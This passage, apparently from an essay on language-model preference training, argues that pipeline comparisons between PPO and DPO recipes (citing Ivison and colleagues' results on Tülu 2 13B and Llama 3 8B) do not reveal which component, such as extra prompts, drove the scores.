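Practitioners may reply that they choose whole pipelines, not losses, so a direct comparison of pipelines is the right evidence for them. A team with a large reward model and enough time to train has good reason to prefer Ivison and colleagues' best PPO recipe, which averaged 62.8, to their DPO recipe, which averaged 61.0.

But the result doesn't show which part of the recipe to keep when circumstances change. Ivison and colleagues tried a PPO recipe with the 70-billion-parameter reward model and extra maths and coding prompts. On Tülu 2 13B it averaged 62.4, still ahead of DPO. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the same recipe averaged 58.9 and DPO 64.1. Attributing the first result to PPO's algorithm would leave the second unexplained. PPO with the same reward model and the original prompts averaged 65.8 on Llama 3, so the extra prompts had lowered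 the score. A team that knew this could fix the pipeline without changing the algorithm, the reward model or the KL penalty.
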